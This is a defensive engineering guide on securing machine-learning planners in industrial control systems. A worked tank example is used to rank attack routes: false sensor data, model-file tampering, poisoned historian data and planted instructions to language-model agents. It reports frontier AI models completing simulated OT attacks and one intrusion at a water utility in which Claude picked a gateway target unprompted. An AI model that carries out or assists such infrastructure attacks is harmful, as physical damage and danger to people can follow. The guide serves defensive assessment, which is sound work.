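# Securing machine-learning planners in operational technology and industrial control systems

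## Learned planners in industrial plants and why they are hard to secure

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or change physical equipment, such as those that open valves, run pumps and hold temperatures in refineries, waterworks, power stations and factories. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also counts building automation and transport systems as OT. For decades, operators or fixed programs have decided what this equipment should do next, including the levels, temperatures and speeds to maintain and the order of steps.

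Some plants now use a learned planner to make some of their operating decisions. A learned planner is a trained model, or an optimiser built on one, that chooses setpoints (the target values a controller must hold, such as a flow or a temperature), schedules, operating modes or sequences of actions. Yokogawa (2023) announced the official adoption of one at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan, and Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, reports more than four years of routine operation on a distillation column. Such planners are hard to secure because industrial security works largely by writing down what each device should do and blocking the rest, and nobody can write down everything a trained model will do.

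### One tank and its control loop

One invented tank with round numbers is enough to show the parts. It has a base area of 20 square metres and a height of 5 metres, so it holds 100 cubic metres. Its normal level is 2.5 metres. Liquid arrives from an upstream unit at 0.8 to 1.2 cubic metres a minute and leaves through a valve at the bottom.

A flow meter on the outlet measures how much liquid leaves and sends the measurement to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves and motors by fixed logic. The PLC compares the measured flow with the setpoint and opens or closes the valve a little. The meter then measures the new flow, and the cycle repeats. This is a control loop, and most of OT consists of such loops. A refinery has a great many of them, and a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers and operator stations, coordinates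 the whole process.

The plant also has an operator screen, which displays the level and flow and lets a person change the setpoint. A historian stores the plant's past measurements, which engineers often use to train a planner. A safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, logic and valves, and brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. On this tank, it trips at 4.5 m and at 0.5 m. According to NIST, the SIS is often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a failure in that system does not disable the protection.

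Control loops can also nest, with one loop supplying the setpoint for another. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. The planner is the slow outer loop: every 15 minutes it sets the outflow somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 cubic metres a minute, and the PLC holds that flow until the next decision. The level then follows from simple bookkeeping:

change in level over one interval = (inflow − outflow) × 15 ÷ 20

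The level stays constant when inflow and outflow are both 1.0. It rises fastest when inflow is 1.2 and outflow is 0.5, gaining 0.7 × 15 ÷ 20 = 0.525 m in one interval. It falls fastest, also by 0.525 m, when inflow is 0.8 and outflow is 1.5.

The planner can work in two ways. In advisory mode a person reads its recommendation and enters it. In closed-loop mode the planner writes the setpoint to the control system itself. (The PLC's own loop around the valve is closed in both cases, which is a common source of confusion.)

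### Where the planner sits

Engineers usually describe the network around such a loop with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment by its distance from the physical process. The version below adds the tank but otherwise follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies abroad.

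| Purdue level | What belongs there | On the example tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Level sensor, flow meter, outlet valve |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | The PLC that holds the outflow |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line: DCS, operator screens | The operator screen |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including historians | The historian and, typically, the planner |
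| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Production targets, orders |

Level 3 suits a planner because the data it needs is already there, and a planner that decides every few minutes does not need to run next to the valve. CISA and its partners place predictive machine learning mostly at Levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at Levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. Their examples for Levels 2 and 3 end with an alert or a recommendation to an operator. A planner in closed-loop mode instead sends its output to a controller, which moves liquid. If a language model on the business network sends commands to a controller, they cross every boundary in the table.

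### Three kinds of learned planner

Reinforcement learning produces the first kind. A program tries actions, receives a score for each result, and adjusts itself towards the actions that score well. For the tank, the score might fall with the square of the level's distance from 2.5 m, with a small penalty for every large movement of the valve. After enough simulated days, the program has become a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in measurements (levels, flows, temperatures, often with some recent history) and returns commands (setpoints or valve positions). The policy runs at a fixed interval, which can be short because the trained function takes little computation.

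Training nearly always happens in a simulator, because trial and error on a live plant would be dangerous. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* that no simulator matches the plant exactly, and that a robot arm that grips well in simulation can misjudge its grip on the factory floor.

An optimiser with a learned process model relies on a model that engineers have fitted to predict what the plant will do next, given its present state and a candidate command. At each decision, the optimiser uses that model to compare many sequences of commands. On the tank, it might plan four hours ahead, which is sixteen decisions, and search for the outflows that keep the predicted level closest to 2.5 m without crossing any limit. It sends only the first outflow to the PLC, waits 15 minutes, reads the new level and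 repeats the search. Optimisers of this kind take in measurements, and often forecasts, prices or production targets, and output setpoints, commonly every few minutes.

This design appeals to an assessor because people still write much of it. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) says that engineers building a conventional controller select or identify a model, encode objectives and constraints, tune gains or penalties, and validate the result under disturbances. When a learned model replaces the hand-built one, the objectives and constraints are still written down, but the optimiser applies the constraints to the tank level that the model predicts. If the model underestimates the inflow by 0.2 cubic metres a minute, the predicted level is 0.15 m too low after one 15-minute interval and 0.6 m too low after four. A fresh reading at each interval corrects the starting point, so the error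 matters most when the tank is already near a limit.

The newest kind is the language-model agent, a program in which a large language model composes procedures or calls tools such as simulators and databases. Its inputs include much more than numerical data. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault-recovery system whose plant data includes sensor and actuator streams, alarms, batch logs, piping diagrams, operating limits and cause-and-effect tables. A knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts about the plant, supplies the relevant parts to the agents. The agents write discrete commands (start this pump, open that valve) or setpoint changes, and a simulation checks the proposal before anything reaches the equipment.

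Such agents tend to act in response to events rather than on a fixed schedule. The agents of Vyas and colleagues start planning when the monitoring software detects a fault, and those in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) subscribe to streams of plant events and issue commands in response. They are also slow compared with a control loop. On a simulated mixing unit of four tanks, Vyas and colleagues measured mean run times of about 33 and 41 seconds with two small, older OpenAI models. That would be fast enough for a tank that needs a decision every 15 minutes, but too slow to hold a valve steady.

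In an earlier experiment on real hardware, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*) let language-model agents regulate two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. A decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. Because the heaters kept warming during this delay, the readings no longer matched the state the model had reasoned about, and the agents needed more rounds of correction. Some of the reasoning was also physically wrong. In one case the model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, and overheated it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the error rates are out of date. Newer models will still act on old readings if the plant changes while they reason, though faster models reduce the mismatch. Vyas and Mercangöz suggested using such agents as advisers before giving them closed-loop control.

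### Why nobody can write the behaviour down

Most PLCs run ladder logic, a programming language that lays out each rule like a rung of a ladder, with conditions on one side and an output on the other. A rung for the tank might sound an alarm when the level exceeds 4.0 m. An engineer can read that rung, predict what it does at any level, and test it just below and just above 4.0 m. Real ladder programs are harder to check because they grow long and contain timers and stored states, but a person wrote each rule for a reason that a reviewer can ask about.

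A learned planner contains no such rules. Engineers choose the data, the score and the size of the network, and a fitting procedure then sets the numbers inside it. The finished policy has no line specifying an outflow of 1.12 for a level of 3.1 m and an inflow of 1.0. Engineers use the score to express what they want, but the policy learns whatever behaviour earned a good score in training. If training rarely brought the tank above 4 m, the score did little to shape the policy's behaviour above that level. CISA and its partners hope that tools for explaining a model's decisions will help somewhat, but they call it an open question whether such tools would be adequate for OT.

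Testing every case is also impractical. Suppose the planner reads the last eight levels, covering two hours, each to the nearest centimetre. Each reading can take about 500 values, so there are 500⁸, or roughly 4 × 10²¹, possible inputs. At a million tests a second, running them all would take more than 100 million years. Most of those histories are physically impossible, since the level cannot move by more than 0.525 m between readings. Excluding them leaves about 7 × 10¹⁶ inputs, which would still take some 2,200 years to test. But an intruder who can alter the readings can also produce the impossible histories, so security testing would have to include them. A distillation column has dozens of sensors rather than the one in this example, which makes the number of possible inputs far larger.

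Engineers can specify the planner's output range, and a filter in front of the PLC should reject any outflow below 0.5 or above 1.5, but a harmful sequence may consist entirely of permitted commands. With the inflow at 1.2, four consecutive outflow commands of 0.5 would carry the tank from 2.5 m past the trip at 4.5 m, even though each command is within range. Whether 0.5 is a good command depends on the level, the inflow and what comes next, which is what the planner was supposed to judge.

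Language-model agents add a further complication because, as CISA and its partners note, developers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input need not give the same output. Operators can turn the randomness down, as Vyas and Mercangöz did, but the models can still behave unexpectedly. In simulations by Vyas and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in five of ten runs with a degraded pump. It switched on every device that the recovery plan in its knowledge graph called for, but it also kept switching on the main pump, which the plan did not call for. Of its 184 activations in that scenario, 71 were superfluous. GPT-4.1-mini, a later model from the same company, had the same plant knowledge and completed all 60 of its runs without such an error.

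That last comparison is good news about progress, but it also means that replacing or retraining the model changes its behaviour. When an engineer edits a ladder program, comparing the two versions shows which rung has changed. Retraining a neural network changes nearly every number in it, and a list of those changes doesn't explain how its behaviour will differ. NIST expects the vendor and the user to test OT software updates thoroughly before installing them, warns that an update may require revalidation, and tells plants to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. OT equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years. A learned planner is poorly suited to infrequent updates because it drifts, which means it loses accuracy when the plant or its inputs no longer resemble the training data. CISA and its partners therefore advise operators to keep updating models with new plant data. The operator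 has to choose between keeping a tested planner as it gradually loses accuracy and updating it, which makes the earlier test results much less useful.

### Security and functional safety

Functional safety concerns physical harm from any cause, while security concerns an adversary. CISA and its partners use "safety" only for harm to people or property from the physical process, and "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. A plant can have one problem without the other. For example, a planner might drain a tank because its training data contained no week of low inflow, which is a safety problem with no adversary. An intruder who copies data from the plant's historian and changes nothing creates a security problem but causes no immediate physical harm.

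Chigullapally and colleagues cite two security failures that reached the physical plant: the Stuxnet worm, which manipulated the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) of uranium centrifuges until the machines broke, and the Triton malware, which attacked a safety instrumented system. A learned planner gives attackers another way to cause physical damage. If false readings are enough to make the planner send bad setpoints, attackers may not need to tamper with a PLC.

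Safety also restricts what a security engineer may do. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. A sensible office measure, such as locking a screen after three wrong passwords, is dangerous in a control room during an emergency. Patches that an office would install overnight must wait for tests and a planned outage in a plant, and the vulnerability stays open until then.

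The two disciplines depend on each other most in the SIS. As long as the SIS is independent, it limits what an attacker gains by deceiving the planner, because it trips the tank at 4.5 m whatever level the planner estimates. But some modern designs let the SIS communicate with the ordinary control system, or put both in one device, and a single intrusion might then reach both. An attacker who only wants to stop production can also drive the tank to 4.5 m, where the SIS will trip as designed.

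Adding a planner also creates failures that the original safety analysis did not consider, with or without an attacker. CISA and its partners call such new failure states inevitable and ask operators to add them to their safety and incident procedures. For example, suppose the planner stops sending commands, the PLC keeps the outflow at its last value of 1.0 cubic metres a minute, and the inflow rises to 1.2. The tank gains 0.2 cubic metres a minute and reaches the upper trip after 200 minutes, even though every component except the planner has worked correctly.

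### The joint guidance of December 2025

The closest thing to an official position on this subject is the guidance that nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025. CISA wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), in collaboration with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber-security bodies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents because the agencies consider their safety and security questions more complex than those raised by older statistical methods or logic-based automation.

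Its four principles ask owners and operators of critical infrastructure to

1. understand AI, including its particular risks and how to develop it securely;
2. consider whether their plant has a good case for using it;
3. establish governance and assurance, which includes testing;
4. embed oversight and failsafe practices. (The introduction calls these "safety and security practices", but the text covers both.)

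According to its disclaimer, the document is voluntary and does not override any existing legal duty. An assessor can cite it as good practice but cannot fail a plant for ignoring it.

The firmest warning is that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI can fabricate plausible but false information. Its scope depends on what counts as a safety decision. Choosing the tank's outflow during normal operation is a control decision, provided that the SIS protects against a bad choice. Deciding whether to bypass the trip at 4.5 m is plainly a safety decision. Fault recovery, the task that Vyas and colleagues gave their agents, is uncomfortably close to one, since the plant already has a fault when the agent begins to plan.

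For planners in general, the agencies advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. On the tank, human approval of every decision would mean 96 approvals a day, which is feasible, but operators may review the later ones less carefully. The guidance offers little more detail for a planner that writes commands. Its worked business case is a model that predicts generator failures, and its monitoring example has read-only access to plant data.

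The agencies also acknowledge that current international technical standards for AI broadly assume deployment in ordinary information technology, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of OT. They point to three documents on securing AI from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute and leave operators to judge whether these apply to their plants. A later guide, published in April by CISA (2026) and other US departments, covers zero trust in OT, an approach built around strict control of identity and access. An assessor of a learned planner therefore has to combine OT security standards such as IEC 62443, which work best when engineers can specify what a device should do, with AI standards written mostly for office systems.

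## Mapping the ways in and ranking them by physical damage

Before limiting or protecting a learned planner, an assessor has to find out who can influence it and how the plant would respond. An ordinary asset inventory leaves out much of this because it lists computers and devices. On the example tank, a wrong production target or a bad batch of training data could produce harmful setpoints while every machine in the inventory works correctly. The survey therefore has to trace each influence from its source to the valve.

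### Drawing the boundary

The assessor starts by listing everything the planner reads. For the tank, that means the level, the measured outflow and the production target from the business network. A language-model agent also reads alarm text, batch logs and maintenance notes, so the assessor also lists the technician who types the notes.

The next entries on the list are everything that can change the model: the historian, the simulator, the reward score used in training, the model file and the vendor's update service. The last entries are everything the planner can write to, which depends on the permissions of the account it uses to log on to the PLC. For the tank, the planner is meant to write only the outflow setpoint, but if its account can also change the level at which the alarm sounds, the alarm limit belongs on the list too.

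Vendor connections are easy to miss. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and that a secretive vendor can leave the owner unaware of functions that connect to outside systems. It is worth asking the vendor where the model runs and checking the answer against the plant's network traffic.

For each item, the assessor records who can alter it, what the planner would do in response, the worst physical result, and which barriers would remain. The planner's response is hard to establish by interview, so an engineer has to feed the altered input to a copy of the planner in a simulator and look at the resulting setpoints.

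The list should also show who can read each item. CISA and its partners warn that collecting operating data in one place helps attackers plan more targeted damage. They also warn that a trained model can retain, in statistical form, measurements that a plant would normally keep only briefly.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

Most plants will want to record the results in the terms of IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for industrial security. The International Society of Automation began the work in 2002 and now develops the series with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The series has different parts for plant owners, the contractors who integrate and maintain systems, and product suppliers, and a planner project usually involves all three groups.

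IEC 62443-3-2, published in 2020, covers risk assessment. The assessment team defines the system and its access points, makes a first estimate of the risk, and divides the system into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets with the same security requirements, and a conduit is a controlled connection between zones. The team then compares the initial risk with the level the owner will tolerate, assesses the zones and conduits in detail, writes down the resulting requirements, and obtains the owner's approval. On the tank, the PLC and its instruments could form one zone, the SIS another, and the planner and historian a third. The vendor's connection would be a conduit.

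Each zone and conduit gets a target security level, which describes the attacker it should withstand:

- Level 1 covers accidental misuse.
- Level 2 covers deliberate misuse by simple means, with few resources and general skills.
- Level 3 covers sophisticated means, with moderate resources and knowledge of automation.
- Level 4 covers sophisticated means with extensive resources and high motivation.

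A companion part, IEC 62443-3-3, sets out the technical requirements for each level. The levels apply requirement by requirement, so a vendor's claim that a whole planner "is SL 3" means little.

This method fits almost any plant, and an assessor will often need it because contracts and certificates refer to it. It is weaker for a planner because it mainly controls who may send what to whom, and the planner is an authorised sender. A level 4 conduit could verify the origin and integrity of every command and still deliver one that sets the outflow of a nearly full tank to 0.5.

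### Methods that start from the damage

Three other methods begin with physical harm and work backwards, and each fills part of that gap.

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE). Its users choose a few events that the organisation could not tolerate and trace the systems, people and information on which each event depends. Assuming that a determined attacker will get into the network, they plan the attack as an adversary would, then change the engineering so that it no longer works. For the tank, the event might be an overflow, and the remedy might be an overflow pipe that drains to a basin and cannot be closed by any network command. CCE takes a lot of expert time, so it suits the one or two worst outcomes at a plant rather than the whole list.

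A security review costs less if it builds on a good, recent process hazard analysis, because process engineers have usually already listed the causes and safeguards for each deviation, such as high level, low flow or high temperature. The reviewer goes down the same worksheet and marks each cause that an attacker could trigger, and each safeguard they could disable, through a network. If an attacker could trigger a cause and disable all the safeguards against it, the plant needs either a safeguard without a data connection, such as a relief valve, or a higher security level.

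The old hazard worksheet was written before the planner was added, so it doesn't account for it. Hazard teams also tend to dismiss two simultaneous independent failures as too improbable to study, but an attacker can deliberately cause both at once.

STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, seems the best match for the planner itself. The analyst models the plant as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, then looks for circumstances in which a command causes harm because it is missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or in force for too long. For the tank, the analyst would write that an outflow of 0.5 is hazardous when the level is above 4 m and the inflow exceeds 0.5, then look for everything that could lead the planner to order it. The method doesn't assume that a component has failed, so it can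 be used on a model that works as trained and still chooses badly. It can produce a great many scenarios, though, and has no built-in way to rank them.

Plant staff with limited time could use the hazard worksheet to find the dangerous states, STPA-Sec to analyze the planner's commands, and IEC 62443-3-2 to record the result. They could keep CCE for anything that might kill people or close the site.

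### Using ATT&CK for ICS and ATLAS together

The people doing this work also need examples of realistic attacks, which they can find in two catalogues maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK for ICS covers attacks on industrial control systems, from first access to the network to effects such as loss of control or damage to property. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, including data poisoning, prompt injection and model theft.

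Neither catalogue is enough alone, because an attack on a planner may include steps from both. Suppose an intruder steals a vendor's login (ATT&CK for ICS) and alters the training data (ATLAS). The retrained planner then orders too little outflow when the tank is nearly full, so the SIS trips and production stops (ATT&CK for ICS again). The assessor can write each route as one chain, labelling each step from whichever catalogue has an entry for it.

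Neither ATT&CK for ICS nor ATLAS fits well the step in which the planner orders too little outflow. ATT&CK for ICS includes unauthorised commands, but this command came from an authorised planner and fell within its permitted range. ATLAS can describe how the attacker corrupted the model, but not how a wrong setpoint affects a tank. Both catalogues also lack the physics that determines how long the plant has before something breaks. The assessor has to use the simulator and consult the process engineers to establish how the corrupted model leads to physical damage.

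### What to assume about the attacker

Assuming that most intruders will not understand the process is less safe than it used to be. Dragos, a US company that sells industrial security monitoring, tracked 26 groups that target OT. According to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026), Dragos found that several state-aligned groups went beyond holding access in 2025 and began mapping control loops. They looked for engineering workstations and copied configuration and alarm files. One of them, which Dragos calls Voltzite, took alarm data to learn what would make a process shut down, as LeMagIT's *L'évolution des menaces dans l'environnement industriel en 2025* reports. On the example tank, an intruder would learn that the process shuts down at 4.5 m.

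This is evidence of preparation more than of damage. A group that Dragos calls Kamacite scanned US industrial devices, but Dragos found no successful break-in from the scanning. Another group, Azurite, steals operating data, but Dragos has not seen it manipulate a process directly.

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reviewed about forty industrial incidents from the second quarter of 2026. The review, summarised in Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), suggests that most attackers still lack knowledge of the industrial processes they target. One intruder who had that knowledge destroyed the refrigeration compressors at an Israeli food producer by holding open the right valves, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide. By contrast, malware aimed at Israeli water plants deleted itself because of a mistake in its targeting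 check.

A learned planner could make knowledge of the plant easier to steal. Its process model predicts how the plant will respond to a command, its score reflects the owner's priorities, and its constraints list the plant's limits. An attacker who copies all three can use a simulator to rehearse an attack.

AI may also supply some of the missing skill. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US contractor that sells cyber-security services, had frontier models attack an isolated copy of a factory network with real controllers. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight objectives, and that one run went from the network perimeter to actions inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Firewalls and network separation slowed the models, but the models often found another route.

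The most important finding for a planner is that a gateway in the supervisory system kept authenticated sessions open with fourteen devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. An intruder on the gateway could therefore reach all fourteen. A planner in closed-loop mode also has standing permission to command controllers, and an intruder on its server may gain that permission.

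Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that people approved every exploit and physical action in these tests, that Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment, and that nobody has independently replicated the results. Frenos, another security company, claims that three leading commercial models produced workable attack plans against simulated water and power systems in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* includes Frenos's caveat that the plans sometimes omitted critical steps or assumed access the attacker did not have.

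The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no product to sell, reported a more modest result. A newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model completed a simulated industrial attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it.

WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes Dragos and Gambit Security's analysis of the best-documented case outside the laboratory, an intrusion at a Mexican water utility. The attacker used Claude and GPT models, and Claude identified a gateway to the water system as a promising target without being prompted to look for one. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the operational systems. Attacks on water utilities in at least seven US states did cause physical disruption in 2026, but nobody has publicly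 attributed them to AI. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes a further campaign against control systems exposed to the internet.

For the tank, it seems prudent to assume an attacker who has a valid remote login, understands the loop as well as its engineers do, can move from the network's edge to the controllers in minutes, and can alter several items at once. This attacker cannot change the pipework or reach equipment without a data connection. IEC 62443 security levels 2 and 3 differ partly in the attacker's knowledge of automation, so if a model can supply some of that knowledge, a zone that once needed level 2 may now need level 3.

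### The dispute over likelihood

Conventional risk assessment multiplies or cross-tabulates an event's likelihood and severity. IEC 62443-3-2 follows this pattern by including an estimate of likelihood in its detailed assessment. CCE instead assumes that a capable attacker will succeed.

The objection to ranking by likelihood is that nobody has good numbers. Waterfall Security Solutions, an Israeli vendor, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. To turn this into a rate, an assessor must guess how many plants were at risk. The rate is 0.57% a year if there were ten thousand plants and 0.0057% if there were a million. The count is also doubtful. Dragos estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks have monitoring, and Help Net Security reports that in many of Dragos's cases nobody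 had collected the data needed to tell whether an attack had occurred. There seems to be no published count of attacks that went through a learned planner.

The likelihood of a successful attack can also change faster than a plant reviews it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time in AISI's tests on a hardened office network, while two later OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. An assessor who had relied on the older model's results would have rated the likelihood of a successful attack on that network near zero. The result does not apply directly to a defended plant, because the network had no human defenders, the models ran without their safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave them a better start than AISI intended.

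There is a good case for considering likelihood as well as consequence. A plant has a limited budget, and ranking by consequence alone can place a route that needs three dishonest insiders as high as one that is open to the internet. Some of the evidence on frequency is also fairly solid, and a ranking should use it. Dragos found that remote-access portals and virtualization services, including vendor tunnels, were the most common way into networks in the ransomware attacks it observed on industrial organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Significant Rise in Ransomware Attacks Targeting Industrial Operations* adds that attackers often used a real person's login.

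On balance, teams should rank attack routes by the physical damage they could cause, because no one knows how often each route into a machine-learning planner is attacked. A team that must record a likelihood can give every route the same value, assuming that a capable attacker will try it and get in, so that likelihood doesn't affect the ranking. If two routes could cause equal damage, evidence about which is more common can decide which to close first.

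### Ranking the ways into the tank

The time available before damage is the one quantity in this assessment that needs no guess about the attacker. At worst-case flows, 1.2 cubic metres a minute enter the tank and only 0.5 leave, so the level rises by

(1.2 − 0.5) ÷ 20 = 0.035 m a minute.

At 0.035 m a minute, the level takes about 57 minutes to rise 2.0 m from its normal 2.5 m to the trip at 4.5 m. If the SIS fails to act, the tank overflows about 14 minutes later. An attacker who gets past the filter on the planner's commands can fill the tank faster by closing the outlet completely. The level then rises by 1.2 ÷ 20 = 0.06 m a minute, reaching the trip in 33 minutes and the rim in 42.

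The ranking also depends on a few facts about the plant. Suppose an alarm horn sounds when the level reaches 4.0 m, and the horn, the planner and the operator screen all rely on one level transmitter. Suppose also that the SIS has its own sensor, that the historian supplies only training data, and that the survey found that the vendor's remote connection reaches the workstation that programs both the PLC and the SIS.

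| Rank and way in | Who can alter it | What the planner does | Worst physical result from 2.5 m | Barriers that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vendor remote access | Vendor staff, or anyone with their login | Nothing useful, because the intruder controls the PLC | Overflow after 42 min | None with a data connection |
| 2. Level transmitter | Instrument technicians, or an intruder on the field network | Sees a false low level and cuts the outflow to 0.5 | Trip after 57 min | SIS only |
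| 3. Setpoint write path | Anyone who can send commands past the filter | Orders more outflow, but the intruder overwrites it | Trip after 33 min | Horn 8 min before the trip; SIS |
| 4. Operator display | Control-room staff, or an intruder on the screen's computer | Nothing, once the intruder switches it to advisory mode | Trip after 57 min | Horn 14 min before the trip, with a false screen; SIS |
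| 5. Model file | Planner engineers, the vendor, or an intruder on the server | Orders 0.5 when the intruder chooses | Trip after 57 min | True screen; horn 14 min before the trip; SIS |
| 6. Historian | Database administrators, or an intruder with their rights | Nothing until retraining, then may order 0.5 at high levels | Trip 57 min after the bad commands begin | True screen; horn 14 min before the trip; SIS |

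The table ranks the routes by their worst physical result, then by how few minutes of accurate warning operators get before it. An overflow ranks above a trip. Among the routes that end in a trip, the level transmitter ranks highest because one false reading reaches the planner, the screen and the horn, so operators get no warning. The write path comes next, with 8 minutes of warning. The last three routes tie at 14 minutes. Of these, the display ranks first because a false screen may lead operators to think the horn is faulty, and the historian ranks last because the attacker must wait for a retraining. If the planner also read its live levels from the historian, the historian would move up alongside the model file.

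A ranking like this is useful mainly because it shows which changes would help. Cutting the vendor's access to the SIS would change the worst result from an overflow to a trip. Giving the horn its own level sensor would provide 14 minutes of warning where there is now none. The warning has to be long enough for operators to respond. If it takes 20 minutes to send someone to the valve, neither 8 nor 14 minutes is enough. Moving the alarm down to 3.5 m would give enough time at the slower rate (29 minutes) but not with the outlet closed (17 minutes).

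The 57-minute figure also applies only if the tank starts at its normal level. An attacker who has mapped the loop can wait until the level reaches 3.5 m, which cuts the time to 29 minutes. At the speed of Booz Allen's fastest reported run, the attacker would need about 16 minutes to reach the controllers, so most of the available time would come from the tank's volume.

One row per item still understates what an attacker can do with several items at once. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined such combinations on a water-treatment testbed with no learned planner. Experts had designed 36 attacks by hand. Software extracted candidate patterns from the recorded data, and after the researchers discarded 86% of them as normal plant behaviour, 117,960 remained, each combining between 2 and 14 sensors and actuators.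 The researchers then tried 24 patterns on the real equipment for a few minutes each. Nineteen disturbed the process, two had no visible effect, and three matched what the plant was already doing. The total of 117,960 is therefore somewhat inflated, but even a tenth of it would be more than any team could list by hand.

In one of those trials, the raw-water tank kept filling after the attack ended and passed 1,000 mm, above the permitted maximum of 800 mm. The example tank has the same problem because its planner decides only every 15 minutes. If someone restores the true level reading just after a decision, the outflow stays at 0.5 until the next one, and the level can rise by another 0.525 m. An attack that ends with the tank above about 3.98 m can therefore still cause a trip. The horn sounds at 4.0 m, and by then removing the intruder and waiting for the planner to recover is no longer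 enough, so an operator also has to open the valve.

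## How false data, poisoned training and planted instructions mislead a planner

Three of the six ways to attack the example tank corrupt the planner's decisions, through the level transmitter, the model file or the historian. The other three bypass the planner. If the planner is built on a language model, an attacker has a seventh way, which is to plant instructions in the text it reads.

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (AI 100-2, 2025 edition) gives these attacks standard names. Evasion is feeding false inputs to a finished model, poisoning is altering the training data or the model, and indirect prompt injection is planting text in material that a language model retrieves. The taxonomy also describes attackers by their goals, what they can alter and how much they know. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets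 in reinforcement learning: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy. On the tank, these are the plant (or the simulator that stands in for it), the level reading, the training score, the outflow command on its way to the PLC, and the model file.

### False measurements at run time

In normal operation, the planner computes its command from the true state of the plant. Under attack, it computes the command from the true state plus an error:

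command = π(s + e), where |eᵢ| ≤ bᵢ for every sensor i

Here π is the policy, s is the true state (levels, flows and so on), and e is the error, which the attacker can change at each decision. The bound bᵢ is the largest error the attacker can put on sensor i, perhaps because a larger one would be noticed. The command then acts on the plant's true state. The attacker looks for the sequence of errors that minimizes the planner's total score, without having to tamper with the policy.

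Ordinary sensor noise fits the same formula, except that nobody chooses e. Random errors partly cancel out over time, but an attacker can push readings in the same direction for an hour, or wait until a false reading would do the most harm.

The damage that a bounded error can do depends on the policy. For example, a fixed rule might use the known inflow to set whatever outflow would return the measured level to 2.5 m. If the reading is 0.5 m too low, the true level rises to 3.0 m and stays there. However the attacker varies the error within that 0.5 m bound, the true level stays between 2.0 and 3.0 m, and reaching the trip at 4.5 m would take an error of 2 m. A trained policy has no such guarantee. A small error might change its output from 1.2 to 0.5 for some history of readings that training never covered.

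### The wind-farm study

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compares random sensor errors with deliberately chosen ones on a simulated wind farm. A turbine slows the wind behind it, so turning the front turbine slightly out of the wind can steer its wake past the next one and raise the total output. The simulated farm had two turbines, a wind of 6 to 7 metres a second from almost due west, and no turbulence. Every 10 seconds, a trained controller read the wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power at each turbine, along with the ten previous values, and adjusted the angles. Its reward was the farm's power relative to a baseline with no steering.

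The adversary was a second network trained with the opposite reward. It received the true state and could bias the wind speed by up to 4 metres a second, the wind direction by 10 degrees, the turbine angle by 20 degrees and the power by 0.5 megawatts. Each bias started at zero and could change by at most a tenth of its limit per step. These limits are generous to the attacker, since 4 metres a second is more than half of the real wind speed.

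The researchers then tried adversarial training, which means training a model under attack so that it learns to cope. They did this in three ways:

- In the "Arms Race", each new controller trained only against the adversary that had learned to beat the previous controller.
- In "Synthetic Self Play", each new controller trained against all the earlier adversaries, drawn at random.
- In "Self-Play", one controller and one adversary trained together.

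For comparison, another controller trained on ordinary noise, which combined random errors with a constant bias under the same limits as the adversary's.

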